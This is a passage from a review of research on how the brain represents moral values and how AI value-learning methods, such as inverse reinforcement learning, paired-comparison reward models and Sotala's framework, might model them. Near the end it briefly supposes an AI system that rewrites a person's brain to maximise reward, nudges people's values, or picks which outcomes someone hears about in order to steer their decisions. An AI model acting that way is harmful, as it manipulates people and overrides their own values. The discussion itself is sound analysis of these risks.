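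Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, conclude from a wider review that moral and other values largely share one system in the brain. Some of their evidence concerns religion. For example, silent prayer activated the reward system in devout Danish Christians, but only in those who prayed regularly. This shows that prayer can be rewarding to people who practise it, but not that their brains could compare prayer with money on one scale.

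### Values that people refuse to sell

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, studied values that people would not trade for money. They scanned 32 people while showing them 62 pairs of opposite statements, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are a Coke drinker", or "You believe in God" and "You do not believe in God". The participants first read the statements, then chose one from each pair. Afterwards, outside the scanner, they could sell their answers by signing a document that stated the opposite.

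For each answer, a participant named a price between $1 and $100 or refused to sell. A dice roll then set an offer, and if the offer was higher than the price, the participant sold the answer for the amount offered. This gives people a reason to name their true price. If Ruth would give up an answer for $30 but asks for $50, she misses a sale she wanted when the offer is $40. If she asks for $10 and the offer is $20, she has to sell for too little.

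Participants, including 11 who did the task outside the scanner, put a price on 59 per cent of their answers on average, but individuals ranged from 8 to 100 per cent. Berns and colleagues treated the answers a person would not sell as sacred values. When most of the scanned participants repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, 96 per cent of their sacred values were the same. They gave "right and wrong" as their reason for 73 per cent of these values, compared with 28 per cent of those they had been willing to sell. This stability is hard to explain if people make up all their preferences when asked. However, refusing to sell doesn't prove that a value is beyond price, because $100 may have been too little.

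As participants read, statements about sacred values produced more activity in the left TPJ and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people retrieve rules. Emory University's *How your brain decides whether to 'sell out'* (2012) adds that sacred values were not associated with activity in reward systems. Berns and colleagues infer that people apply such values as rules, without weighing costs and benefits. The researchers checked that the statements' length, grammar and richness of meaning did not explain the result. But inferring the use of rules from active brain regions has the same weakness as Greene's inference about emotion.

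The lack of reward activity is even weaker evidence, because Berns and colleagues added the response to the statement a person chose to the response to the one they rejected. Suppose the vmPFC encodes value and responds at +9 to "You are not willing to kill an innocent human being" and at −9 to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". For a mild preference between Coke and Pepsi, the responses might be +1 and −1. Both pairs add up to zero, so the analysis could show no difference between sacred and ordinary values even if the vmPFC encoded value exactly as the common-currency hypothesis predicts.

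Berns and Ugazio both link moral values to the TPJ and find no sign of them in the usual reward regions, but Berns's result is on the left side of the brain and Ugazio's is mainly on the right. Both studies also used analyses that could have missed a signal in the reward regions. An AI system should therefore not assume from this evidence that people keep moral values separate from everything else they want. It also should not assume that every value has a price. If Ruth would refuse any payment to say that she doesn't love her children, a system that recorded her price as $101 would misrepresent her values, regardless of where in her brain the refusal comes from.

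### Whether the brain computes value at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the possibility that the brain does not compute values. Everyone else in the dispute so far assumes that it does and asks where. Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons follows the values researchers calculate, but deny that this shows the neurons' purpose is to encode value.

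Part of their argument concerns what value means in economics, where a utility function only describes choices. An animal that follows simple rules may choose consistently enough for a researcher to fit a utility function to its behaviour, even if its brain contains no utility values.

Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may instead learn directly what to do. Suppose a monkey stores only a tendency to choose juice A, which grows whenever A turns out better than the monkey's recent average and shrinks when it turns out worse. If A is usually better, the monkey will eventually choose it almost every time. The tendency does not estimate how good A is, since it keeps growing whether A is better by a little or a lot. But it would generally be stronger for offers that a researcher had assigned a higher value, so a neuron that encoded the tendency would look like a value neuron.

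The consistency of animals' exchange rates is some evidence against this. If a rat will give up two grain pellets for a banana pellet and one and a half cellulose pellets for a grain pellet, it should give up about three cellulose pellets for a banana pellet. Gardner and colleagues found that their rats' preferences were consistent in this way. A common scale would produce this consistency automatically, whereas separate tendencies for each pair of flavours might not. However, the rats experienced every pairing during the experiment, so they could have learned the right tendency for each.

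The stimulation experiments are a stronger reply, although Ballesta and colleagues did not design them as one. The current pushed monkeys towards the juice with the wider range, as expected if the current adds to a value signal that adapts to the range. Someone who thinks the neurons carry tendencies to choose would have to explain why those tendencies also adapt to the range. Ballesta and colleagues also argue against the theory that an animal accepts or rejects each offer in turn without comparing values. If that theory were right, weak stimulation should have disrupted choices during the first offer as well as the second.

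Alternatively, the OFC may represent what kind of situation the animal is in. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) compares this *task state* theory with the value theory. Its example is a person waiting to cross a road. If they go now, they have a 0.6 probability of reaching the other side and a 0.4 probability of ending up in hospital. If they wait, they stay on the pavement. A map of these states and the routes between them does not include how bad it is to be in hospital, but the person needs the map to choose well.

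The value theory does not easily explain some effects of brain damage. Animals with a damaged OFC can still learn which objects bring food and remember what they learned before the damage. Both should be difficult if the region stored the objects' values. Neurons in the region also signal which rule applies in a task, even though a rule is not a value. Padoa-Schioppa replies that the values an animal learns from experience and the values it uses in economic choice may be unrelated. This defends the theory but makes it less general, because it no longer explains how experience shapes choice.

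The task state theory also has a counterexample. In one experiment, monkeys had to choose pictures from one set four times in a row and then from another set, with no signal showing where they were in the sequence. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did this as well as healthy ones. Barack describes an attempt to combine the theories, in which the OFC sets or updates the values of states that other regions may represent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the OFC uses the structure of a task to predict outcomes in general, and that value is just one of the things it predicts.

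The two theories can be hard to tell apart in a moral choice. Suppose Daniel sometimes wants criticism and sometimes wants reassurance, and Ruth values honesty more when he wants criticism. Activity in a region of Ruth's brain that registered only which one he wanted would correlate with how much she values honesty. If the task state theory is right, an AI system learning from that region should treat its activity as showing how Ruth understands the situation, and use other evidence to learn how much she values honesty.

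### What a match with a fitted model can establish

A brain state encodes a value only if it carries information about that value and affects judgement or choice. A correlation between brain activity and a fitted model is evidence only for the first condition, and it is good evidence only if the experiment separates value from things that usually vary with it, such as importance, attention and the kind of situation.

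By this standard, the evidence is strongest for monkeys choosing between juices. Their neurons track value across different juices and screen positions, and stimulating the region changes their choices predictably. The region probably carries something close to the value of each juice and affects what the monkey does, although the experiments with rats suggest that animals can make similar choices without it. For moral values in people, the studies above found only correlations in small groups. Such results can depend on one person. *Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value*, a study of 21 people, initially located the value signal in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, but found a stronger signal in the vmPFC after excluding one outlier.

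Even a reliable value signal might give an AI system little new information. If researchers identify the signal by how closely it follows numbers they calculated from Ruth's choices, a system that reads it may get only a noisier version of the information it already had from those choices. Recordings are more useful when they separate two reasons for the same choice, as in Crockett's experiment on money and pain. To find out how citalopram affected Ruth, researchers would want to measure her response to Daniel's distress separately from her reluctance to speak. But in Crockett's experiment, the strength of people's brain responses to a stranger's pain did not predict whether they would cause that pain.

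## How people learn moral values from consequences

If Ruth's reluctance to criticise her friends' work is a learned estimate, the basic update rule predicts that the reluctance will weaken once her criticism starts to turn out well. Brain recordings cannot test this kind of prediction when people already know what each option will bring, so several teams have set up choices whose results people have to discover.

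### Learning to spare a stranger pain

Model-free and model-based learning usually favour the same action, so experimenters need a task that separates them. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) had 36 people make 272 choices each to avoid electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. A participant first chose between two pictures. One led to a blue zone about 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to a yellow zone, and the other did the reverse. Inside the zone, the participant chose between two more pictures and found out whether that choice had produced a shock. The risk of a shock from each of these pictures kept drifting, so participants had to keep learning. At the end, the participant and the stranger each received a tenth of the shocks produced by the choices made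 for them.

Unusual trials are informative because model-free and model-based learners respond to them differently. Suppose you choose picture A, which normally leads to the blue zone, but this time you land in the yellow zone and the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner rates A by how it turned out and switches to picture B. A model-based learner works out that the danger is in the yellow zone and that B usually leads there, so A is still the better choice. If A had led to the blue zone as usual and the stranger had been shocked, both learners would switch.

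Participants used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. They abandoned their first picture more often after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to themselves, whether or not the route had been the usual one. Lockwood and colleagues summarised the mixture with a weight from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), which averaged 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. Carelessness about the stranger is unlikely to explain the difference, because participants took equally long over both kinds of choice and behaved the same way after outcomes without a shock. In simulations, the two kinds of learning led to about the same number of shocks, so the difference did not leave the stranger worse off.

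Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people by default avoid any action that has just hurt somebody else. For example, if a friend cried while Ruth was criticising his poems, she might stop criticising anyone's work, even though she knew he had lost his job that morning and could be crying about that.

The participants also rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. Those who rejected such harm more strongly tended to be more model-free when protecting the stranger (r = 0.37). Crockett's theory predicts this, since it attributes the refusal to push a man off a footbridge partly to a stored value for pushing. But the analysis was exploratory, and with 36 people the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.62.

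Another result from the same people fits the theory less well. They judged the wrongness of 23 harmful actions, which varied in how much the victim would suffer and in how unpleasant the action would be to perform. The people who switched most after hurting the stranger gave more weight to the victim's suffering. If model-free learning attaches values to actions, these model-free learners should have given more weight to how unpleasant the action was. Lockwood and colleagues point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which might explain this. If so, the correlation of 0.37 is poor evidence that people reject sacrificing someone because of a stored aversion to the act, since some people may just respond more strongly to having caused harm.

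Experiments with rewards have not reproduced the difference. In *Prosocial learning* (Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues, 2023), 36 players earned points either for themselves or for an observer who sat beside them and graded their performance. How they learned did not differ significantly between the two conditions. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults earned points for themselves or for an anonymous future participant. When playing for the other person, they planned less, their model-free learning was slower, and they earned 624 points, compared with 662 for themselves. The gap in planning was smaller among people who generally gave more weight to others' interests.

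Planning earned more in Huang and colleagues' task but not in Lockwood's, so Huang's participants seem to have made less effort for a stranger. Lockwood's participants reacted more strongly to a stranger's shock than to their own, which does not look like a lack of effort. A single task that used both pain and points could show whether causing pain explains the difference.

### Keeping money and pain apart

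Lockwood's participants tracked one kind of outcome, but most moral choices have several. If Ruth tells Daniel the truth, he may be hurt, she may feel awkward, and he may save thirty stamps. She could store one combined number for telling the truth, or store a separate expectation for each outcome and combine them when she chooses.

Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, devised a way to tell these apart. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols. The lucrative symbol had an 80 per cent chance of giving them the larger sum of money and an 80 per cent chance of giving another person a painful shock. The considerate symbol usually gave them less money and the other person a harmless shock. Of 79 online participants, 29 came to prefer the considerate symbol, 24 came to prefer the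 lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference.

Suppose a participant gives a weight of 0.2 to money and 0.8 to the other person's shocks. If a good outcome counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, the lucrative symbol's expected value for money is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Once the participant has learned everything, the expectations are:

| | Lucrative symbol | Considerate symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Money | +0.6 | −0.6 |
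| Shocks | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Weighted total | −0.36 | +0.36 |

Someone who stored only the totals in the bottom row would choose the considerate symbol, and so would someone who stored the two rows above it and worked out the total each time. After ten choices, the experimenters announced that there would be no more shocks, or no more money, and watched the eleventh choice. If the shocks stop, a person who has only the totals will keep choosing the considerate symbol, because they can't tell how much of the −0.36 came from shocks. A person who stored separate expectations for shocks and money can ignore the shocks and see that the lucrative symbol is now better.

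Participants' choices changed at once when the outcome they cared about most was removed. They had been choosing their favourite symbol about 80 per cent of the time, but now chose it about half the time, before seeing any new results. Removing the outcome they cared about less made no difference. They were not just starting afresh after any announcement, because their choices did not change in this way in blocks where one symbol was better for both people. This counts against the idea that the mind stores only a combined value for each action. The results are still compatible with a common scale, because people could put money and pain on one scale at the moment of choice, as all the models that Fornari and colleagues fitted assume.

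It is less clear why people moved only to about 50 per cent. Someone who knew which symbol paid better should have switched to it once money was all that mattered. In the model that fitted best, people's preferences affect what they store, so the considerate participant above would store 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for money instead of 0.6. Participants' later reports support this. Considerate participants were about 18 percentage points better at telling the two symbols apart by their shocks than by their money, while lucrative participants were better at telling them apart by money. But a person who cares little about money might choose almost at random even when they know which symbol pays better, and Fornari and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this kind predicts nearly the same choices. The evidence that people learn less about what they don't value therefore comes more from the reports than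 from the choices.

The result seems to conflict with Lockwood's, because researchers usually treat a quick response to a removed outcome as a sign of model-based learning. But the two experiments tested different abilities. Lockwood's participants had to reason about which picture usually led where, while Fornari's had to remember which kinds of outcome had followed each symbol. A person could keep two running averages for a symbol, one for money and one for shocks, without reasoning about what leads where. That person would look model-free in Lockwood's task and flexible in Fornari's. Fornari and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which would require changing Crockett's theory, in which the model-free system stores one value for each action.

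The separate expectations also matter for a system meant to learn Ruth's values. Suppose Ruth discovers that Daniel enjoys blunt criticism. If she had stored a single negative value for "telling a hurtful truth", she would need several good conversations to change it. If she had stored her friends' distress separately, she could become frank with him that evening. Over the first ten choices, all of Fornari's learning models fitted equally well, so a system that observed Ruth's choices only while nothing changed could not predict whether she would adjust to Daniel slowly or at once.

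In a laboratory version with 27 people, participants could also give up some or all of €6 to reduce another person's next shock. Those whose choices between the symbols showed a lower weight for money gave more, whereas standard empathy questionnaires did not predict how much people gave. The online participants, however, received the announcements in several blocks, which may have taught them to track money and shocks separately. Participants were also deceived about the shocks, because they were watching recordings.

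### Learning which way of deciding to trust

People may learn about ways of making decisions as well as about particular acts. Maier and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant read 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a comparison of harms and benefits favoured the other. In one dilemma, you are climbing a rope ladder out of a sinking ferry, and a man frozen with fear is blocking it. If you push him off, he will probably die, but the people below you could escape.

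After each choice, participants read what happened. Maier and colleagues had randomly assigned half of them to a version in which the cost-benefit option always ended well. If they pushed the man, everyone else was saved, and if they left him, they all drowned. For the other half, following the rule always ended well. If they pushed the man, he took the ladder down with him, but if they left him alone, he soon fell off by himself and the others climbed out.

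In the first experiment, when cost-benefit choices succeeded, the share of people making them rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last. When following rules succeeded, that share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent. A learning model predicts the direction of both changes, which appeared after only a dozen outcomes.

Maier and colleagues explain this by applying the basic update rule to strategies:

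Q(strategy) ← Q(strategy) + α[M − Q(strategy)]

Q is the estimated moral value of relying on a strategy, which is either cost-benefit reasoning or following rules. M is the participant's own rating of how good the outcome was, from −1 to 1. The probability of using cost-benefit reasoning next time is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ[Q(cost-benefit) − Q(rules)]))

The larger τ is, the more a given difference between the estimates affects the choice. Suppose both estimates start at 0, α is 0.2 and τ is 5. You push the man, the others survive, and you rate the outcome 0.8. The estimate for cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that you will use it in the next dilemma rises from 50 to 69 per cent.

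The rival model applies the same rule to acting and refraining. The two models make opposite predictions when the next dilemma is about a vet who develops vaccines by experimenting on animals and is wondering whether to quit. The rule against killing animals favours quitting, which counts as acting, and cost-benefit reasoning favours staying. Someone who has learned from the ferry dilemma that cost-benefit reasoning works will stay, while someone who has learned that acting works will quit.

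When cost-benefit choices succeeded, learning about strategies best explained the choices of 86 to 93 per cent of participants in the three experiments that compared the models. When following rules succeeded, it best explained the choices of only 28 to 42 per cent, and learning about acting and refraining was a better explanation for most people. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because comparing costs and benefits is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules, and learning from one dilemma that it is best to tell the truth doesn't teach a person whether to kill. Some participants for whom rules succeeded may also have learned to refrain from acting, since that was the rule-following option in eight of the 13 dilemmas.

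Maier and colleagues found that at least 95 per cent of people showed some kind of learning, and infer that at most 5 per cent stick to moral rules whatever the consequences. That inference is too strong, because the dilemmas covered fraud and stolen records as well as killing. A person who refused to kill in every case could still count as a learner by becoming more relaxed about stolen records.

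### Whether the lesson carried over

Maier and colleagues tested whether participants had learned only how the experimenters' stories tend to end, or had also changed how they made other decisions. They asked participants afterwards how far they agreed with harming some people to help more. In each of the first three experiments, people who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed agreed more, by about half a standard deviation. Participants also divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research. The experimenters carried out one participant's decision with real money. In the second experiment, those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others.

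That difference was barely statistically reliable. A third experiment, with more than twice as many people, found no reliable effect on donations overall, but it did find one among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about strategies. The fourth experiment tested for an effect only among such people, and moved the final questions to what looked like an unrelated study by researchers at another university. An average of two hours later, the strategy learners' convictions and donations still differed according to which outcomes they had seen. They were probably not trying to please the experimenters, since only about 2 per cent thought they had met any of them before.

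But Maier and colleagues could identify strategy learners only from choices made after people had begun to see outcomes. People who already leaned towards the approach their group's outcomes rewarded, whether cost-benefit reasoning or following rules, may have looked more like learners. The learners in the two groups might then have donated differently even if the outcomes had taught them nothing. The models allowed for people with a constant leaning, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The evidence for an effect on stated convictions in the first three experiments is stronger, because the effect appeared when the researchers compared everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

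It is also unclear whether participants' values changed or only their beliefs. In the second experiment, they predicted the results of new dilemmas, and those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed were more optimistic about such choices. But they did not differ from the other group in how they felt about imagining themselves firing a prop gun at an actor's face, which is unpleasant but harmless. So the outcomes seem to have changed what people expected from breaking a rule, but not how they felt about acts that resemble violence. De Font-Reaulx's chain of reasons can explain this without any change in basic values. On this account, participants always wanted the passengers to live, and changed their minds about how to save them. In the learning model, too, a participant's rating M already depends on caring about the passengers, and the experiment does not explain where that concern came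 from.

An AI system should therefore not treat a person's reliance on rules as a fixed trait. If Ruth follows the rule against lying because the exceptions she made always went wrong, she may want the system to tell her when an exception would work. A system that chose which outcomes she heard about could also change how she decides without giving her any argument.

### Being surprised by a feeling

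In these experiments, people learned from a shock, a sum of money or a rating of a story's ending. If values are concepts that carry feeling, as Sotala proposes, people should also respond to the difference between how they expected to feel and how they do feel, which psychologists call an emotion prediction error. In 2021, Joseph Heffner and two colleagues compared this error with the ordinary reward prediction error in four experiments with 1,016 people.

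In their first experiment, 364 people played 20 rounds of the ultimatum game. Before each offer, they predicted how much money they would get and marked on a grid how pleasant and how aroused they expected to feel. They saw the offer, marked how they actually felt, and then accepted it or punished the other player by refusing. Surprises in money, pleasantness and arousal all predicted punishment, but unexpected unpleasantness predicted it best. According to the fitted model, a typical player who was not surprised had about a 7 per cent chance of refusing. The chance rose to 19 per cent if the money was one standard unit less than expected, and to 35 per cent if the feeling was one standard unit worse than expected.

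In another experiment, some choices did not affect the player's own payment, which removed money as a motive. For example, players could accept a low offer or cut the other player's share to match their own. Unexpectedly bad feelings still predicted punishment, though no better than unexpectedly low offers did. In the last experiment, people with significant symptoms of depression relied more on surprises about money than on surprises about feeling, while the other participants did the opposite. This suggests the two kinds of surprise are at least partly separate.

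But the comparison depends on how the researchers scored the feelings. When they used the offers and feelings instead of the surprises, the offer predicted punishment better than the feeling did. Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, in *Emotion and prediction errors*, raise a related problem about a later experiment. When a model included both the pleasantness people felt and the surprise, only the pleasantness predicted behaviour. For money, the amount and the surprise both mattered. A reported feeling may already include the surprise, since an offer of $1 feels worse to someone who expected $5. Or people may punish because they feel bad, without comparing the feeling with any forecast. They may even feel worse because they have already decided that the other player deserves punishment.

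A surprise can lead someone to refuse an unfair offer without teaching them anything. In a later experiment, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025) studied learning directly, using electrodes to record participants' brain activity as they got to know how their partners behaved. *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* reports that surprises about feeling were linked to participants' choices when they knew little about a partner. One brain wave mainly followed surprises about reward, while another, the P3b, followed surprises about feeling more consistently and was linked to later choices. But Vollberg and colleagues note that the P3b reflected the size of a surprise but not whether it was pleasant, and a learner needs to know both to correct an estimate. The P3b may show that something important has happened, while another signal may show whether to raise or lower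 the estimate.

### Lessons that take longer than an afternoon

The longest delay in Maier's experiments was about nine hours, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted until the following week. The outcomes were also much clearer than in ordinary life, because the same strategy succeeded every time and participants found out at once. Maier and colleagues report preliminary evidence that people still learn when a strategy succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. But if Ruth praises Daniel's novel, the refusals may arrive a year later, and he may never tell her about them. If she lies and nobody finds out, she has no bad outcome to learn from.

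People also learn from feedback that has no moral content. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, asked 130 people to save one of two groups of hostages, each drawn as figures inside the dots of a die. Both groups always contained the same number of people. After each choice, some participants were told they were "correct" if they had saved the group spread over more dots, and others if they had saved the group spread over fewer. They learned these meaningless rules within 30 trials and kept following them when the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, participants abandoned the rule they had learned when following it would have meant saving fewer people. Feedback can apparently teach people something that looks like a moral rule, but in this study it did not override their existing preference for saving more people.

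People learn much of their morality from parents' praise and punishment, friends' disapproval and teachers' arguments, rather than from the results of their own choices. Kusev and colleagues mention research in which an introductory course in moral philosophy changed students' moral views by making them rely less on intuition and more on deliberation. Maier and colleagues think their experiments most closely resemble learning from stories, such as those in which Robin Hood breaks the rules and things turn out well. But storytellers choose the outcomes, so a child who hears that the boy who cried wolf lost his sheep learns what adults want children to believe about lying, which may differ from what usually happens to liars. An AI system that tried to predict a person's honesty from the outcomes of their own truths and lies would miss everything they had learned from other people and from stories.

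## AI systems trained on human judgements

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system to help her write to Daniel. It drafts two messages, one that gently tells him the truth, that his novel is dull, and one that praises it. She picks the first. Developers train their systems on many such choices, so it matters what a system should infer from hers.

On Sotala's theory, Ruth's choice is a clue to how honesty and flattery feel to her. On Crockett's theory, her choice reflects the total of several votes, and the AI system should find out whether she reasoned about the consequences or recoiled from a lie. De Font-Reaulx would want to know what she thought each message would do to Daniel. If she made up her preference on the spot, the wording of the drafts may have decided it, and she might choose differently next week. Most AI systems learn none of this. They score each message, and her choice raises the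 score of the gentle truth.

### Preferences in place of values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this practice to three assumptions. The first is that preferences adequately represent human values. The second is that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible. The third is that aligning an AI system with people's preferences will make it behave safely and in line with our values.

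A review of 94 papers by Smart and colleagues suggests that the practice is widespread. They found that most of the papers left values undefined and used preferences instead, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, and 91 per cent did not say whose values they meant. Only 29 papers said how many people had rated the AI systems' answers. One paper that did address whose values it meant, about training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the paper's own labellers and researchers. In other papers, language models did the rating instead of people. Smart and colleagues also report that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as unchanging, but this figure is unreliable because pairs of annotators agreed on the question only 51 per cent of the time.

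McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They had looked for articles that tried to define the term, so the wider literature may define it even less clearly.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that they act to get as much reward as possible. A reward function fits if no other available action would have earned the person more, and many functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose Ruth can tell a gentle truth, change the subject or lie, and always tells the gentle truth. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in that order, fit her behaviour, but so do 3, 1 and 2, so we can't tell from it whether she would rather change the subject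 or lie. A reward of zero for every option also fits, because then no option is better than the one she chose.

Researchers deal with this by adding requirements. One popular method, maximum entropy, matches the observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. Such a requirement narrows the choice of reward functions but doesn't guarantee that the selected one is Ruth's. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that comparisons can help, because a person can compare two options that they would never choose. Ruth could say whether she would rather lie or change the subject, even though she does neither.

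### Scores from paired comparisons

A reward model learns from such comparisons. It gives every option a score r, and the standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Suppose the model gives the gentle truth (A) a score of 2 and the praise (B) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's predicted probability that Ruth will pick the gentle truth is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 per cent.

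Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. If Ruth picks the gentle truth, the error is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If she picks the praise, the error is 0 − 0.82 = −0.82. With a learning rate of 0.2, this second error lowers the score of the gentle truth by about 0.16 and raises the score of the praise by the same amount. The difference between the scores shrinks to 1.17, and the predicted probability that she picks the gentle truth falls to 76 per cent. Ruth might learn from her friends' reactions by a similar rule, except that the error here depends on what she chose rather than on how things turned out for her. Developers then train a language model to write messages that the reward model scores highly.

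The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in score grows. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers consistently overpriced long shots, so their mistakes were not random. The formula also assumes that all options lie on one scale. If someone always prefers apartment 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the formula gives each apartment in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, even though the person always makes the same choice.

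Options that people cannot rank cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone picks a lawyer's career over an artist's half the time, so the two careers get equal scores. Suppose they also pick the lawyer's career with two extra days' holiday over the same career without them 95 per cent of the time. The formula then implies that they will pick the lawyer's career with the extra holiday over the artist's 95 per cent of the time too. But most people in Messerli and Reuter's experiment who had found neither career better still found neither better after one was improved.

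Finally, pooling many people's choices into one score hides their disagreements, as the average answer to the footbridge case did. The score also doesn't record their reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions and preference orderings make it hard to distinguish values from other signals, and proposes "thick" models with enough structure to separate a lasting value from a passing preference.

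### A map of concepts and feelings

Sotala proposed a system that would learn more than a ranking, first identifying a person's sources of reward. Sotala lists food, pain, the pleasantness of emotions and moral intuitions, and suggests that needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships may also belong on the list. Researchers are unlikely to think of every source, but the system could search for them itself if it had a suitable definition.

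Next, the system would map the person's concepts and how good or bad each one feels, and use the map to rank outcomes, much as the person's brain does. If the map did not cover a situation, the system would simulate the person living in it, estimate how much reward they would get, and predict how they would come to value it. To settle conflicts, it would predict which side would eventually feel right to the person. It could consider far more intuitions at once than a human can, so it might suggest cases the person had not thought about.

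The last part is a check on the system's own behaviour. A system designed only to maximise Ruth's reward might rewrite her brain so that everything pleased her. Sotala proposes that the system evaluate its own plans as outcomes. It would have to check whether having a machine rewrite her brain is acceptable under her values, and would not be allowed to do it otherwise.

This check can conflict with the simulation. Suppose the system considers moving Ruth into a group of friends who praise everything. The simulation may predict that she would enjoy it and come to value flattery, even though the plan conflicts with her present values. Sotala's rule bars the system from acting against her present values, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give her predicted future values when ranking outcomes that the system doesn't cause.

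Sotala also imagines many AI systems coordinating to guide the world's population towards values that as many people as possible could accept. The check would be weaker in that case because people influence one another's values, so Ruth's approval of a change might depend on friends whom the systems had already nudged.

### Sotala's criteria and Sezener's proposal

Sotala sets eight criteria for a definition of human values, four on whether it is correct and four on whether it would be useful to a value-learning system. The closest rival Sotala found was a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, which uses inverse reinforcement learning. In Sotala's description, Sezener treats a person as a reward mechanism plus a decision mechanism, either of which can be any computer program, and identifies the person's values with the rewards. The system searches for the program that best explains the person's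 actions, and starts by favouring simple programs. The table gives Sotala's assessment of both.

| Criterion | Sotala | Sezener |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Partly; leaves out less emotional reasoning | Allows realistic and unrealistic models |
| Fits differences between people | Yes | Yes |
| Testable | Not yet | Not yet |
| Connects with existing theories | Moderately | Could, but does not yet |
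| Can represent any value | Yes, since any concept can be a value | In principle, but may not find plausible ones |
| Inner conflict | Partly | Apparently not |
| Changing values | Yes | In principle |
| New situations | Simulates the person in them | Only if the learned rewards happen to extend as the person would extend them |

The preference for simple programs explains several of Sezener's weaker results. In the usual version of this method, each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. If "Ruth likes pleasing people" is 20 bits shorter than a more accurate description of her values, it starts with about a million times the weight. Enough evidence could overcome this, but Ruth's everyday behaviour may fit both descriptions. Knowledge of psychology could rule out the simpler one, but Sezener's proposal uses none.

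Sotala criticises both proposals but is not an independent judge, having designed a framework of his own. The claim that "any concept can be a value" means only that his framework can accommodate every value, and Sezener's can too. Sotala concedes that his framework would not have predicted that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgements, and that the brain may contain several learning systems, while the framework describes one.

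Much of what is needed to build Sotala's system does not exist yet. Nobody has defined a source of reward in the way the search needs, or found a way to measure how each of a person's thousands of concepts feels to them. If Byrnes is right, asking people would favour the values they are pleased to have. Brain recordings are not nearly precise enough. The feelings also change with hunger, fear and company, so the system would need many maps, or one that describes how they vary.

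Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by treating alignment as a security problem. An attacker who understands human intuitions could look for cases that people judge differently but the system's utility function scores the same. A function that scores only outcomes is vulnerable to this attack. For example, it gives the same score to diverting a trolley and dropping a man through a trapdoor, because each kills one person and saves five. Aliman and Kester propose a function that also takes into account the situation before the act, the act itself and who is judging.

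They also argue that the function needs information about affect, because affect enters every human judgement. But even if affect enters every judgement Ruth makes, a system could still predict her judgements from whatever causes the affect, such as the description of the act.

### Rules for choosing a kidney patient

Other researchers have kept the paired comparison but modelled the person judging more realistically. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses people's choices about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Fifteen people took part in one study and 40 in another. The descriptions included how many dependents each patient had, how many years of life the transplant would add, and how much the patient drank.

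In the model by Cousins and colleagues, the judge first simplifies each fact, for example by noting only whether a patient has any dependents, and then combines the results into a choice. The researchers also invented judges with known rules. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who had waited over six years, and then added random noise. Suppose patient A would gain ten years, has one dependent and has waited seven years, while patient B would gain eight, has three dependents and has waited two. Before the noise is added, A gets three points and B gets one. A model that gave equal weight to every dependent would give B more credit for dependents than A, but this judge gives both the same.

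Cousins and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on 70 per cent of the choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study | Second study | Invented judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
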